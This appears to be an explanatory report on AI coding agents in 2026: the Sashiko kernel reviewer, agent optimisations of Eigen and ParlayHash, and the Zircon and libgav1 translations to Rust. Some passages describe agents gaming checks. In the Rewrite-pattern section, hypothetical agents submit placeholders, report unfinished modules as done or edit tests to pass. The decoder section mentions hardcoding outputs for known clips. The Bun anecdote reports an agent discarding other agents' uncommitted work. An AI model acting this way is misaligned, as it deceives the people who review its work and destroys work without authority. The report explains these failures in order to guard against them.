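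The significance of the 20% also depends heavily on what it is a share of. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain one bug each, and Sashiko finds 54 of those bugs.

- If at most 20% of its reports are false, developers receive no more than 13 false reports along with the 54 real ones.
- If it raises a false alarm on 20% of the 900 sound patches, they receive 180 false reports, and precision falls to 23%.

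The mention of manual checks suggests that people judged a sample of the reports, which fits the first reading. Precision would then be above 80%, which would be impressive for a system that never runs the code. But with a small sample and many borderline cases, the true figure could be lower.

Sashiko's output also varies between runs on the same patch. It may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, or find a different one. One way to use this variation is to run the review twice and combine the results.

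In the earlier example with 100 bugs, suppose a second run also reports 30 real bugs and 20 false ones. If 18 of the real bugs and 5 of the false ones were also in the first run, the combined list has 42 real bugs and 35 false ones. Recall rises from 30% to 42%, while precision drops from 60% to 55%. The same checking stage as before would then leave about 38 real bugs and 3 or 4 false ones, which is more real bugs and fewer false ones than either run reported before checking. By removing most false reports, a reliable checking stage makes extra runs practical, so it can improve recall as well as precision.

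The extra searching still costs money, and Sashiko's documentation warns that reviews may be expensive, depending on the number of patches, their complexity and the model. Sashiko may also send large parts of the kernel's code and history to the company that runs the model. This hardly matters for Linux, whose code and history are public, but a business with private code would need to consider whether to share it.

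### What its builders and users learned

Eight months after the launch, *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) argued that code review, not code generation, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Coding agents do not speed up development on their own, Gushchin and Brewer wrote, even as they get better at writing code. They thought this was especially true of the Linux kernel, where a patch is of little use until others trust it.

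A /teamwork team that writes code for days gives reviewers more to read, and someone has to trust that code before it becomes part of a project like Linux. An automatic reviewer helps only if it saves reviewers more time than its false alarms waste, so it makes sense that three of Sashiko's eleven stages merge and filter what the others found.

The builders also gave the model instructions to supplement its general knowledge of programming. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the system combines its staged procedure with general instructions and separate ones for individual parts of the kernel. The separate instructions are useful because rules that are correct in one part of the kernel may be wrong in another, and a reviewer that doesn't know the local rules will raise false alarms about code that follows them. Chris Mason, a kernel developer, wrote the first versions of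 the instructions.

A developer of Lustre, a file system for large computer clusters, came to a similar view from outside the kernel project. In a comment on the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2026) wrote that connecting a language model to a code-review tool is not especially difficult, and that the valuable part was the series of steps that finds and validates real bugs. Paf had contributed code to Sashiko and was clearly enthusiastic about it, so this is not a neutral assessment, but Paf was also adapting the system to another large codebase.

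Sashiko's results vary between runs, so a single good review could be luck. The Linux Foundation therefore asks anyone who changes Sashiko's AI-related parts to run at least several reviews before submitting the change.

Not all kernel developers welcomed Sashiko. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that in July 2026 the system became the center of a dispute about AI in kernel review. Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and called AI a clearly useful tool. His support makes it easier for Sashiko to stay in use, but it doesn't show how often the system is right. The maintainers who receive its emails can judge that better, and they can record which comments led to a fix.

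## Speeding up existing libraries

An agent that speeds up a working program has an easier start than one that searches for unknown bugs, because it can compare its results with the old version's and measure its progress with a clock. By the end of August 2026, /teamwork agents had contributed faster code to two open-source C++ libraries. Eigen does linear algebra, the arithmetic of vectors and matrices. ParlayHash is a hash table, a structure for looking up data by a key, and many threads can use it at once. (Threads are sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time.)

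Google described the Eigen work as "SIMD fast-paths" and said the ParlayHash work doubled insertion throughput and cut memory use by 25%. Its announcement didn't identify the patches, the processor or the workload, and it gave no figure for Eigen, so readers can't tell from these numbers how much faster their own programs will run.

### SIMD and Eigen's fast paths

An ordinary processor instruction adds one pair of numbers, while a SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instruction adds several pairs at once. SIMD instructions use wide registers, which are small storage areas inside the processor. On Intel and AMD chips, an SSE register holds four 32-bit numbers, an AVX2 register holds eight and an AVX-512 register holds sixteen. Adding two lists of 1,003 numbers takes 1,003 ordinary additions, but with registers that hold eight, it takes 125 SIMD additions and three ordinary ones for the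 remainder.

Eigen calls the contents of one such register a packet. Eigen's *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI agents working on the library, lists separate packet code for x86, ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and several other processor types. If a vector has three numbers and a packet holds eight, all three numbers are remainder, so the SIMD code processes none of them. According to Eigen's change history, one release improved multiplication of small and medium-sized matrices by adding half and quarter packets.

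A fast path is separate code for a special case that the general method handles correctly but slowly. The same change history includes an older example. To multiply two large matrices, Eigen cuts them into blocks that fit in the cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor. Preparing the blocks saves time if the processor then uses each number many times. If the second matrix has only one column, the processor uses each number in the first matrix just once, so most of the preparation is wasted. Eigen therefore checks for this case while the program runs and switches to simpler code for multiplying a matrix by a vector.

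Independently of /teamwork, developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, made a similar change for IBM's POWER10 processor. Their description, *llamafile : ppc64le GEMV forwarding for FP32*, reports a 5% to 15% gain in total speed. It lists the machine, the three models tested and the older method used for comparison, so another owner of a POWER10 could repeat the test. Google's summary of the Eigen work gives none of these details.

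Fast paths can introduce errors because they bypass the general method's safeguards. The Eigen project warns agents in particular about aliasing, when the input and output occupy the same memory. Suppose a matrix swaps the two numbers in a vector, so (3, 7) should become (7, 3). A faulty fast path writes the result straight over the input. It copies the 7 into the first position, then copies the first position, which now holds 7, into the second, producing (7, 7). A test that stores the result in a new vector would not catch this error. The project advises agents to fall back on the general method when in doubt.

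### Many threads in one hash table

A hash table uses a calculation called a hash function to turn each key into a position in an array. If the function turns "Ana" into 5, the program stores Ana's phone number in slot 5 and later looks there to find it. Sometimes two keys get the same position, and the table handles this with a rule such as trying the next slot. These collisions become more common as the table fills up, so a hash table keeps some slots empty and moves to a larger array when too few are left.

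This is harder when several threads share the table. Suppose one thread is adding Ana while another is adding Ben, and both names lead to slot 5. If both threads find the slot empty before either writes to it, one entry overwrites the other, and the program reports no error. A lock prevents this by making one thread wait, but with a single lock for the whole table, 64 threads can't add entries any faster than one. Concurrent hash tables therefore lock only a small part at a time, or use atomic instructions, which check that a slot is still empty and fill it in one indivisible step.

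Growing the table is especially awkward because other threads need to use the entries while they are moving. *DLHT* (2024) describes a different concurrent hash table, in which several threads move the index while other requests proceed. It also notes that some leading designs give up basic functions for higher throughput. Throughput alone can't show whether a table has become faster or merely does less.

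Google didn't explain how the agents improved both speed and memory use in ParlayHash. One way to improve both, which the agents may or may not have used, is to store entries side by side instead of allocating memory separately for each one. In a personal blog post, mohakchugh estimates that an entry with an 8-byte key and an 8-byte value takes about 72 bytes in an older type of hash table and 18 in a more compact one.

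The 25% also depends on the size of the entries. Saving 8 bytes per entry is a 25% reduction for 32-byte entries but only 4% for 200-byte ones. The benefit of doubled throughput similarly depends on how often a program inserts entries. A program that builds a huge table from scratch might get nearly all of the benefit. A program that does 95 lookups for every 5 insertions would finish only 2.5% sooner, assuming lookups and insertions originally took equally long.

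### Measure, change, test, measure again

Programmers usually optimise code in a loop, which suits agents because a program can check most of the steps:

1. Time a fixed workload, called a benchmark, and use a profiler to find out which functions take the most time.
2. Change one of those functions.
3. Run the test suite, and discard the change if a test fails.
4. Run the benchmark again, and keep the change only if the program is faster.

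With the roles Google published in May, an Explorer could study the profile, a Worker could make and time the change, and the Critic and Auditor could check the result.

A function's share of the running time in the profile limits how much the loop can gain by speeding it up. If a function takes 40% of the running time, making it twice as fast shortens the whole run by 20%, and no improvement to it can save more than 40%. An agent that spends a day on a function that takes 2% can shorten the run by at most 2%.

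Timings are less reliable than they look, so Eigen tells agents to run benchmarks only on an idle machine, one at a time, and to use medians. It also suggests alternating between the old and new versions. If a processor slows down as it warms up, running all the old version's benchmarks first would make the new version look slower than it is.

Agents that work for days can also mistake chance for improvement, because they can try so many changes. Suppose a team tries 50 changes that have no effect on speed, and its timings vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 2%. The luckiest change will typically appear to be about 4.5% faster. The team should therefore time the winner again in fresh runs before keeping it, to check that the gain is real, because a gain due to chance will usually shrink or vanish.

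Human experts also get misleading results. Ankerl (2026), who develops a C++ hash map, used SIMD to check four positions at once. He describes several times when the benchmark misled him and lists ideas that didn't work. He published his measurements with the processor, compiler and compiler settings he used.

A correctness test that requires identical digits would reject some good code. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A SIMD sum typically changes the order by keeping several subtotals and combining them at the end. In autumn 2026, Eigen added a warning to its documentation that the results of matrix products can depend on the cache sizes the library detects.

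Eigen allows small rounding differences for ordinary numbers to gain speed, but for special values such as infinity it requires exactly the result the standards prescribe. An agent could make a function faster by leaving out the check for infinity, and tests that used only ordinary numbers would still pass.

### Faster on one benchmark, slower on another

The size of the data can completely change the result. On a personal site, dmatth1 describes using SIMD to speed up a filter, a compact structure that tests whether a key might belong to a set. The measurements come from a 2.8 GHz Intel Xeon processor.

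| Size of the filter | Time per lookup, ordinary code | Time per lookup, SIMD code | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MiB | 12.73 ns | 3.70 ns | 3.4 times |
| 128 MiB | 35.84 ns | 29.18 ns | 1.2 times |
| 1 GiB | 41.41 ns | 35.90 ns | 1.15 times |

The smallest filter fits in the cache, so the processor spends most of its time calculating, which SIMD makes much faster. With larger filters, both versions spend much of their time waiting for main memory. A test of only the smallest filter would therefore show a speed-up of 3.4 times, even though a user with a larger one might get only 1.15 times. The doubled throughput of ParlayHash could also depend on the size of the table, which Google didn't give.

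A change that should speed up a program sometimes slows it down. AVX-512 registers are twice as wide as AVX2 registers, but according to a comment in Eigen's matrix multiplication code, performance with AVX-512 is about 20% worse without a special adjustment. The programmer who wrote it had found that the adjustment worked but did not yet have a good explanation.

A benchmark's choice of keys can hide a weakness in a hash table. Many fast tables store one extra byte per slot to hold a short fingerprint of the key. Elastic, a search software company, explains that a single SIMD instruction can compare 16 of these fingerprints at once. Ankerl (2026) compared twelve designs and found that most used this method. Even so, Google's absl::flat_hash_map took 1.7 times as long as a rival from the Boost libraries to determine that a key was missing. A benchmark that looked up only keys in the table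 would not measure this difference. Google's two figures also would not show it if the ParlayHash agents had doubled the speed of insertions by making lookups of missing keys slower.

The remedy is to measure many cases. Eigen's benchmark for multiplying a matrix by a vector varies the matrix's size and shape, the number type and the direction in which the code reads the matrix. In *Optimize products for small objects*, an old proposal to speed up small products, Guennebaud wanted an exhaustive performance test on different compilers and processors before anything else. Agents are well suited to this tedious work if they have access to the different machines.

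### Trillion-edge graphs and TPU kernels

Google Research's November announcement also includes performance problems involving trillion-edge graphs and TPU kernels, but these are harder for outsiders to check than a patch to a small library.

A graph is a set of points joined by edges, such as accounts on a social network and the connections between them. Storing each of a trillion edges as two 8-byte numbers takes 16 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. A program may have to spread the graph over many machines, and can then spend more time moving data than calculating. Agents can check a new method on a small graph by comparing its output with that of a simple, slow program. But the method's speed on a small graph is a poor predictor of its speed on the full one, because the small graph may fit on one machine or even in its cache.

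A TPU kernel is a routine that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on Google's AI chips. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, recent optimisation work for TPUs included the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few parts of the network.

The best kernel depends on the model and the chip, and both change quickly. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) argue in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that newer kinds of model need more from a chip than faster arithmetic. Making a kernel's arithmetic more efficient may not speed it up if the chip is waiting for data. A kernel that agents tuned for an older TPU may also need retuning for the next one.

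### Review by the maintainers

Google reported that it had "landed" the Eigen and ParlayHash changes in the official libraries. Before accepting a change that passes the tests, maintainers also have to decide whether the gain justifies the extra code, which they will have to keep working for years. They may reject a fast path that saves only 3% on one processor.

Eigen's rules cover several problems that an agent could miss on its own computer. Agents should add new packet instructions to the code for every processor that supports the type of number involved. If an agent forgets to restrict an instruction to the chips that have it, the code may compile on the agent's machine but fail on an older one. Agents must also include a benchmark with any speed improvement, cite the published work they draw on, and wait for a person's approval before submitting a change. They may not copy code with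 an incompatible licence, which a performance test would not detect.

Accepted code can still be wrong. Eigen is a mature library with a large test suite, yet nine changes by Rasmus Munk Larsen in early December 2026 fixed 136 defects in it, according to the changes' titles. Sixteen of these were in the code for products, evaluation and storage, on which much of the library's speed depends. Maintainers also reverse optimisations that turn out badly. One of Eigen's autumn changes stopped the library from unrolling certain loops for wide packets. Unrolling repeats the body of a loop to save the processor some bookkeeping, but it can make the program larger without making it faster.

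It is also unclear how independent the review was. Google's announcement didn't name the reviewers, and Google has an interest in Eigen because its machine-learning library TensorFlow relies on part of it. That interest also gives Google a reason to want a careful review, since a mistake in Eigen could break its own software. A comment from an outside maintainer on what the patches improved, and on which machines, would be stronger evidence than the word "landed", as would the patches still being in place after a year of use on other people's hardware.

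Others besides Sashiko's builders worried about reviewers' time. On the day of the November announcement, Google's *This Week in Open Source for November 13, 2026* (2026) warned that automated tools were producing code faster than maintainers could review it. Two weeks earlier, Google's *This Week in Open Source for October 30, 2026* (2026) had pointed readers to the AI policies of more than 200 open-source projects. Some of Eigen's recent changes came from accounts called eigen-review-bot and eigen-fix-bot, so its developers presumably automate part of the work themselves.

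## Translating the Zircon kernel from C++ to Rust

Like the agents that optimised Eigen, agents that translate a program can compare their work with the old version, but they replace the whole program instead of a few slow functions. Google's largest reported translation is of Zircon, the kernel of its Fuchsia operating system. In two weeks, agents running Gemini 4 Argon translated the kernel's remaining C++ into about 800,000 lines of Rust.

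A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. It determines which program runs on each processor core and which memory each program may use. The kernel can close a web browser that malfunctions, but a malfunction in the kernel may stop the whole machine. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything else on the device.

OSnews describes Fuchsia as a general-purpose open-source operating system built on Zircon, a microkernel. A microkernel does only the most basic jobs, such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs outside it, so translating Zircon doesn't make Fuchsia's drivers safer. Google has used Fuchsia in its Nest Hub smart displays since 2021, so mistakes in the kernel could affect devices in people's homes.

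### Memory errors in C++ and in Rust

A C++ program can ask for a block of memory, give it back and then carry on using it. The compiler accepts this:

```cpp
Message* m = new Message("hello");
delete m;     // gives the memory back
send(m);      // uses it anyway
```

By the time `send` runs, the block may hold another program's data. This error, called use-after-free, is hard to find because it often has no visible effect. An attacker who can choose what goes into the block next may be able to take control of the kernel.

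In Rust, every value has one owner, and whoever gives the value away can no longer use it:

```rust
let m = Box::new(Message::new("hello"));
drop(m);      // gives the memory back
send(m);      // the compiler rejects this line
```

Rust also lets code borrow a value temporarily, but it allows only many readers or a single writer at a time. This rules out data races, in which one thread changes memory while another is using it without coordination. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* lists use-after-free, data races and dangling references (references to memory that is no longer valid) among the errors the compiler catches before the program runs.

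The compiler often can't catch a read past the end of a list, because it can't know how long the list will be. Rust therefore checks the position while the program runs and stops the program if the position is out of range. In a kernel, that may crash the whole device, but a crash is still better than letting an attacker read whatever memory lies beyond the list.

Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* reports that Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas told a security conference in 2019 that memory errors caused about two thirds of the Linux kernel's vulnerabilities. Linux's developers still decided against a full rewrite, and use Rust mainly for new parts to avoid destabilising C code that has worked for years. A full rewrite would also have been a far larger job than Zircon's, since the Linux kernel had about 34 million lines of C in April 2025.

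### Unsafe code

Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, a description of a project to translate C into Rust, explains that Rust guarantees memory and thread safety if a program compiles and neither its own code nor its dependencies use "unsafe". A kernel can't avoid "unsafe" because it has to write to fixed addresses that control devices, set up the tables that determine which memory each process can use, and run processor instructions that Rust's compiler can't check.

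All of this requires unsafe code. Most of the compiler's checks still apply there, but the programmer can also access memory through a raw pointer, an address that isn't guaranteed to hold valid data. If an unsafe line writes to address 5,008 instead of 5,000, the damage may appear much later, in correct safe code that stores data at 5,008.

A program translated entirely into Rust can therefore be hardly any safer than before. SoftwareSeni's *ai assisted code translation from c to rust* gives the example of C2Rust, an automatic translator whose output is entirely unsafe, and suggests thinking of that output as C in Rust syntax.

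Cornelißen gives the total number of lines for Zircon, 800,000, but not the share that is unsafe code, which would be more informative. If 5% of the lines are unsafe, people have 40,000 to check for memory errors by hand. If half are, they have 400,000, and the translation has achieved much less.

The old program's structure could raise this share. Wolfgang Grieskamp, quoted by Bitfield Consulting, argues that programmers have to design code for Rust's ownership rules from the start. In C++ kernels, objects often point to each other. For example, a process may keep a list of its threads while each thread points back to the process. An agent that keeps this structure so that the old tests still work may have to use raw pointers or add bookkeeping that the original didn't need.

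### The Rewrite pattern

Google used its Rewrite pattern for the translation. Its two main rules, as Cornelißen describes them, are that a module's turn comes only when everything it depends on compiles, and that the team checks the result against the original test suite, which nobody has changed. In order, the work goes like this:

1. Find out which modules each module uses, and put the ones that use no others first.
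2. Start on a module only when the modules it uses compile.
3. Translate it and get it to compile.
4. Run the original tests. If one fails, change the translation and leave the test alone.
5. Move on to the modules that were waiting for this one.

A hypothetical kernel might have three modules. `pages` hands out blocks of memory called pages. `messages` uses `pages` to store a message until another program reads it. `requests` receives instructions from programs, such as "send this message", and passes them to `messages`. The order is therefore `pages`, `messages`, `requests`.

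Without this order, an agent might start with `messages`. It needs some version of `pages` to make its code compile, so it writes a placeholder:

```rust
fn get_page() -> usize {
    0x1000
}
```

This function always returns the same page. A test that sends one message and reads it back will pass, but if a program sends two messages before the first is read, the second overwrites the first. The agent may have meant to replace the placeholder later, but if its summary lists the `messages` module as finished, the other agents have no reason to check. Under the Rewrite pattern, no agent starts on `messages` until `pages` exists in Rust, so the agent doesn't need a placeholder.

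The compile rule isn't enough by itself because the placeholder also compiles, so an agent assigned to `pages` could submit those three lines as its translation. The original tests catch this because one of them requests two pages and checks that their addresses differ, and the placeholder returns the same address twice. Holding `messages` back until the tests for `pages` pass would be safer still, since an agent could otherwise spend hours building on a module that is about to change.

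Suppose `messages` is ready, and an original test sends an empty message and expects an error, but the Rust version accepts the message. The team judges the module by the original test, so the agent has to add the missing check to the code. Editing the test to expect success would be quicker, and the agent could give a plausible reason for it, such as that empty messages are harmless, but the module would still fail the original test. Finally, the tests for `requests` send a message through all three modules, which may expose a mismatch between modules that each worked alone.

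In a real kernel, parts of the code can depend on each other in a circle. The code that allocates memory may need a lock, the lock may need the scheduler to put a waiting thread to sleep, and the scheduler needs memory, so a team can't translate each part after the ones it depends on. The team could translate the whole circle as one module, or keep part of it in C++ until the rest is ready.

C++ tests also have to be able to call the Rust code. Developers usually give the Rust functions an interface that C++ can use, but data often passes through it as raw pointers. If the translators keep these interfaces so that the old tests still run, they also keep some unsafe code.

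The order limits how many agents can work at once. In the three-module kernel, only one module is ever ready. In a large kernel, many modules don't depend on each other, so agents can translate them in parallel, but the agents still need separate workspaces. Jarred Sumner learned this when he used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. He had divided 1,448 files among 64 agents, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. About two minutes in, one agent set aside its uncommitted changes, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards uncommitted work.

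### Two weeks and 800,000 lines

Cornelißen reports that a quarter of Zircon was already in Rust when the agents started. The agents wrote about 57,000 lines a day, and the new code passes all of the kernel's unit tests and boots on ARM hardware. For comparison, *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports that the whole Linux kernel had just over 90,000 lines of Rust in August 2026. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft engineer whose target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The agents on Zircon worked faster than that, though the number of engineers who helped them is unknown.

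The quarter already written in Rust probably made the job much easier. Its developers had got Rust and C++ to build together in one kernel and had settled how the two languages call each other, so the agents could copy those conventions. A team starting on a kernel with no Rust would have to work them out first.

Accounts differ on what the 800,000 lines are. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon in a post on 30 September, six weeks before the research results. *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on that post, describes Argon as moving large codebases to Rust, the largest being more than 800,000 lines of Zircon. Dariusz Hałas, writing about the same post in the Polish magazine iMagazine, takes the figure to mean lines of C and C++ that the agents were to replace. The Chinese article *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives it as more than 800,000 lines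 of kernel code "including" Zircon, so the total may include other kernels. Cornelißen, writing in November, takes it to be the amount of new Rust.

The first, second and last of these could all be true if the Rust is about as long as the C++ it replaced. Cornelißen's reading is the latest and most specific, so it is probably the best one to use. It implies that the finished kernel has more than a million lines, because the 800,000 don't include the quarter that was there before. If the figure covers the whole kernel, the agents wrote only about 600,000 lines.

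Antipov reports that Google addressed worries about an AI-written kernel in its launch post. Google said that the code doesn't go into production blindly and that changes go through automatic and manual checks, emulation and ordinary review. Emulation means running the kernel on a simulated machine, where a crash does no harm. These precautions are sensible, but they are steps to complete before anyone uses the kernel. Passing the unit tests also comes before production, and neither Antipov nor Cornelißen reports that the kernel is running on any product.

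Human experts took part, as in all of Google Research's November results, but it isn't clear how often they stepped in. Collaborating with the agents could mean anything from answering a couple of questions to repairing the scheduler by hand.

Google has not given the cost either. At roughly ten tokens per line, writing out 800,000 lines once takes 8 million tokens, or $80 at Argon's launch price of $10 per million output tokens. The actual cost was surely much higher, because agents also read code, plan, review and throw away failed attempts. Bun's translation added over a million lines and used 690 million output tokens before Sumner merged it, which is hundreds of tokens per added line. Willison (2026) cites an estimated cost of $165,000. Zircon's translation may have cost a similar amount, which would still be far less than paying engineers to do the same work for years.

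Argon was not the best coding model available. In Google's own comparison, it scored 55% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%, according to Antipov. 凤凰网 reports that some Google employees found Argon's programming uneven, especially in user interface design, while others disagreed. Interface design has little to do with kernels, but the FrontierSWE scores suggest that the order of work and the existing tests contributed to the Zircon result, and that other strong models might manage a similar translation with the same procedure.

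### How little a boot proves

Booting is a good test of a kernel because the processor has to start, memory has to work and the first programs have to run. A serious mistake in any of these usually stops the machine at once, so a kernel with a placeholder like `get_page` would fail to boot.

But booting adds less to the evidence for Zircon's translation than it seems to, because much simpler kernels boot too. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a Rust kernel of about 5,100 lines that boots in an emulator and passes all its own tests. Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes a more ambitious kernel that an agent wrote under his direction in eleven days. It boots far enough to start the standard services of Rocky Linux, a version of Linux for servers. Kurtzer calls it a research prototype, says it has had no independent security audit, and doesn't claim it is ready for production. Zircon's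 translation is much larger and had an established test suite to satisfy, so the evidence for it is better.

An ARM boot also never runs Zircon's separate code for Intel and AMD chips.

### Faults that unit tests miss

Zircon's original unit tests are good evidence because they predate the translation, but people wrote them to catch the mistakes a C++ programmer might make while changing one function. Replacing every function at once can introduce mistakes that the test writers never thought to check for.

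A writer on Google Cloud's blog used Antigravity to translate a much smaller program and concluded that unit tests weren't enough. The tests passed, but they didn't cover the program's long list of installation locations, or the cases with zero, one or several agents active at once. Antigravity's agent had also failed to follow a convention for adding context to error messages, which the writer noticed only while reading the code.

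Timing errors are probably the most worrying kind in a kernel. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a function called a handler. The C++ code might turn interrupts off before taking a lock, while the Rust translation takes the lock first. If an interrupt arrives between those steps and the handler needs the same lock, the processor core is stuck permanently, because the handler is waiting for code that can't continue until the handler finishes.

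Rust's compiler accepts either order because neither misuses memory, and the tests will almost certainly pass even with the wrong one. If the gap between the two steps lasts a billionth of a second and the relevant interrupt arrives 100 times a second, the chance of hitting the gap is one in ten million each time the function runs. A test suite that runs the function 1,000 times would have a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the fault, while a device that runs it 1,000 times a second would freeze about once every three hours.

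Tests that run on an ordinary computer also need a stand-in for the hardware, which can be wrong. In the 38-minute Windows kernel, one of twelve tests failed at first because all the test threads shared one stand-in for the processor's interrupt level, whereas each real processor core has its own. The agent corrected this. If a stand-in instead allowed errors that the hardware does not, a faulty kernel would pass.

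A translated kernel can pass its tests and still be slow. A scheduler that searches a list of all threads to find the next one will pass every test with five threads but may be far too slow with 5,000. The first Rust version of libgav1, Google's other large translation, ran four times slower than the original. Cornelißen gives no speed measurements for Zircon.

### Security after the translation

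If most of the new kernel is safe Rust, an attacker should find far fewer memory errors to exploit. Ubuntu, whose developers replaced basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions, offers some evidence from outside Google. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Ubuntu's Rust tools drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs. This is encouraging for memory safety, but a translation can still introduce other kinds of vulnerability.

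For example, a kernel must check that a program has permission to do what it asks. If an agent leaves out one such check, the Rust code can still be memory-safe while letting any program read another's data. Tests in which every program has the right permissions will still pass. The omission will be detected only if someone has written a test that attempts that particular operation without permission.

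Hałas similarly warns against confusing memory safety with correct logic. He slightly overstates Rust's benefits, though, by including memory leaks among the problems it solves. A safe Rust program can still fail to free memory it no longer needs, and a kernel that keeps doing this will eventually run out.

A faithful translation also doesn't add protections that the original lacked. Alexander Popov, a Linux kernel developer, examined Fuchsia from an attacker's point of view while Zircon was still in C++, and OSnews reports that he found some important security measures missing. Fuchsia's developers may have added them since. If they haven't, the Rust version will lack them too, and no test in the old suite will fail because of it.

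Formal proof could give much stronger evidence for the most dangerous parts. Klaus describes work on verifying Linux's Rust code with Lean 4, starting with Binder, which passes messages between programs on Android. Writing exact specifications for 800,000 lines would take enormous work, so starting with the unsafe code would make more sense.

### Reading and maintaining the new kernel

At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read the new code once, which is well over a year of full-time work. Ten people could do it in less than two months. Google can afford that, but it would take several times longer than the translation did, and reading the code at that speed would not guarantee that anyone understood it well enough to repair it in an emergency.

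Fuchsia's developers know the C++ version, including which odd-looking lines work around chip faults, and they can look up who added those lines. Much of that knowledge still applies if the agents kept the old structure and comments. If they reorganised the code to suit Rust, it may be better but unfamiliar to everyone on the team. The developers can ask an agent to explain or repair it, but they would then depend on agents for maintenance as well as translation.

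The evidence for Bun's Rust version is more convincing. Bun's test suite has a million assertions (individual checks) and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. When a fault appeared, the aim was to fix the process that generated the code instead of patching the code by hand. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since 17 June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to a statement Willison quotes. Errors in a kernel are more serious than errors in a JavaScript runtime, so Zircon needs at least as much evidence. Google could run the old and new kernels on the same requests, compare the results, and then put the Rust version on a small number of real devices for several months.

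## Rewriting the libgav1 video decoder

Google's agents used the Rewrite pattern and Gemini 4 Argon to translate libgav1, Google's decoder for the AV1 video format, from C++ into Rust. Comparing the results of an old and a new program on the same input is much easier with a video decoder than with a kernel, because a decoder should turn the same file into the same pictures every time, while a kernel's behaviour depends on when devices interrupt it.

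According to Cornelißen, they wrote about 170,000 lines of Rust whose output is bit-exact with the original's. The first version was four times slower than the C++. The agents then received profiling tools and a speed target, and the Rust version ended up 20 to 30% faster than the original. (Leiphone gives 170,000 as the number of C++ lines the agents replaced. Both accounts could be right if the two versions are about equally long.)

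### What an AV1 decoder does

One uncompressed frame of 1080p video contains about 3.1 million numbers, two thirds of them for brightness and the rest for colour. At 30 frames a second, that is 93 million numbers every second. AV1 files are far smaller because they mostly store how each part of a frame differs from a prediction. To rebuild a frame, the decoder works through these steps:

1. Read the compressed instructions for each block of the frame.
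2. Predict the block, often by copying a similar area from an earlier frame.
3. Turn the stored correction into pixel differences and add them to the prediction.
4. Smooth the frame. A page about librav1e, an AV1 encoding library, lists three filters for this, one of which softens the edges between blocks.
5. Keep the finished frame, because later frames may copy from it.

A decoder has to be exact because of the last step. If a rounding error makes a pixel 101 instead of 102, the decoder may copy the wrong value into the next frame and add another error there. After a few hundred frames, the picture can visibly smear. The AV1 standard therefore prescribes the exact result.

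A decoder also reads untrusted files, since a browser plays whatever video a web page sends it. An attacker could make a file that causes the decoder to copy a block from 5,000 pixels beyond the edge of the frame. If the C++ code doesn't check the position, it reads memory unrelated to the video. This makes decoders good candidates for a memory-safe language.

Speed is the third requirement. At 30 frames a second, the decoder has 33 milliseconds for each frame. Hancke (2026), in *Vector Vibing to speed up Opus encode by 20%*, explains that programs like this spend most of their effort repeating the same arithmetic on long rows of numbers, which is ideal work for SIMD instructions. Programmers go to great lengths to exploit this. The rival decoder dav1d has about 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 lines of assembly, instructions written by hand for particular processors, according to Prossimo's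 *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder*. (Prossimo is an initiative that moves widely used software to memory-safe languages.)

### Comparing every pixel

A tester checks for bit-exact output by decoding a set of videos with both programs and comparing the frames. A ten-second 1080p clip has 933 million numbers to compare. Testers can save space by storing a checksum for each frame instead, a short number that almost certainly changes if any pixel does.

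Suppose a decoder must average two predicted pixels, 100 and 103, by adding them, adding 1, halving the result and dropping any fraction, which gives 102. If an agent leaves out the "add 1", the Rust version gives 101. No viewer would notice, but the checksum of the first affected frame no longer matches. The agent can then compare the two programs' intermediate results for that frame to find the block and the step where they diverge.

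The C++ version provides the expected output for any video, so nobody has to work it out by hand, as they would for a unit test. This also makes cheating harder, because an agent could hardcode the output for three known clips but not for a thousand it has never seen.

AV1 decoders use whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences that occur in Eigen, so even heavily optimised SIMD code can match the original's output exactly.

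A test for bit-exact output is only as reliable as the reference program it compares against. According to docs.rs' *rusty_av2d 0.1.1*, the documentation of a Rust decoder for AV1's successor, the AV2 standard isn't final and has no official test files, so "correct" means only that the output matches the current reference program. Google was in a better position with AV1, which has been a finished standard since 2018.

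### Files outside the test set

Test videos exercise only the decoder features they use. Chromium's official project page, *libgav1*, lists support for AV1's Main, High and Professional profiles, which cover different levels of colour detail. If all the test clips were ordinary web videos in the Main profile, the tests would miss a mistake in code that only the Professional profile uses. Neither Cornelißen nor Leiphone identifies the videos Google used.

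Even a varied set of test files may contain only valid ones. For rav1d, a Rust translation of dav1d, Prossimo's *AV1 Decoder* planned to use dav1d's built-in tests and a collection of AV1 files from Netflix. Files from a working encoder are good for finding wrong pixels, but they rarely test how a decoder handles a download that breaks off in the middle of a frame. Two decoders could match on every intact video and still differ here. The C++ decoder might check for missing data, report an error and let the player carry on, while a Rust translation without that check might try to read past the end of the data, which would make Rust stop the program.

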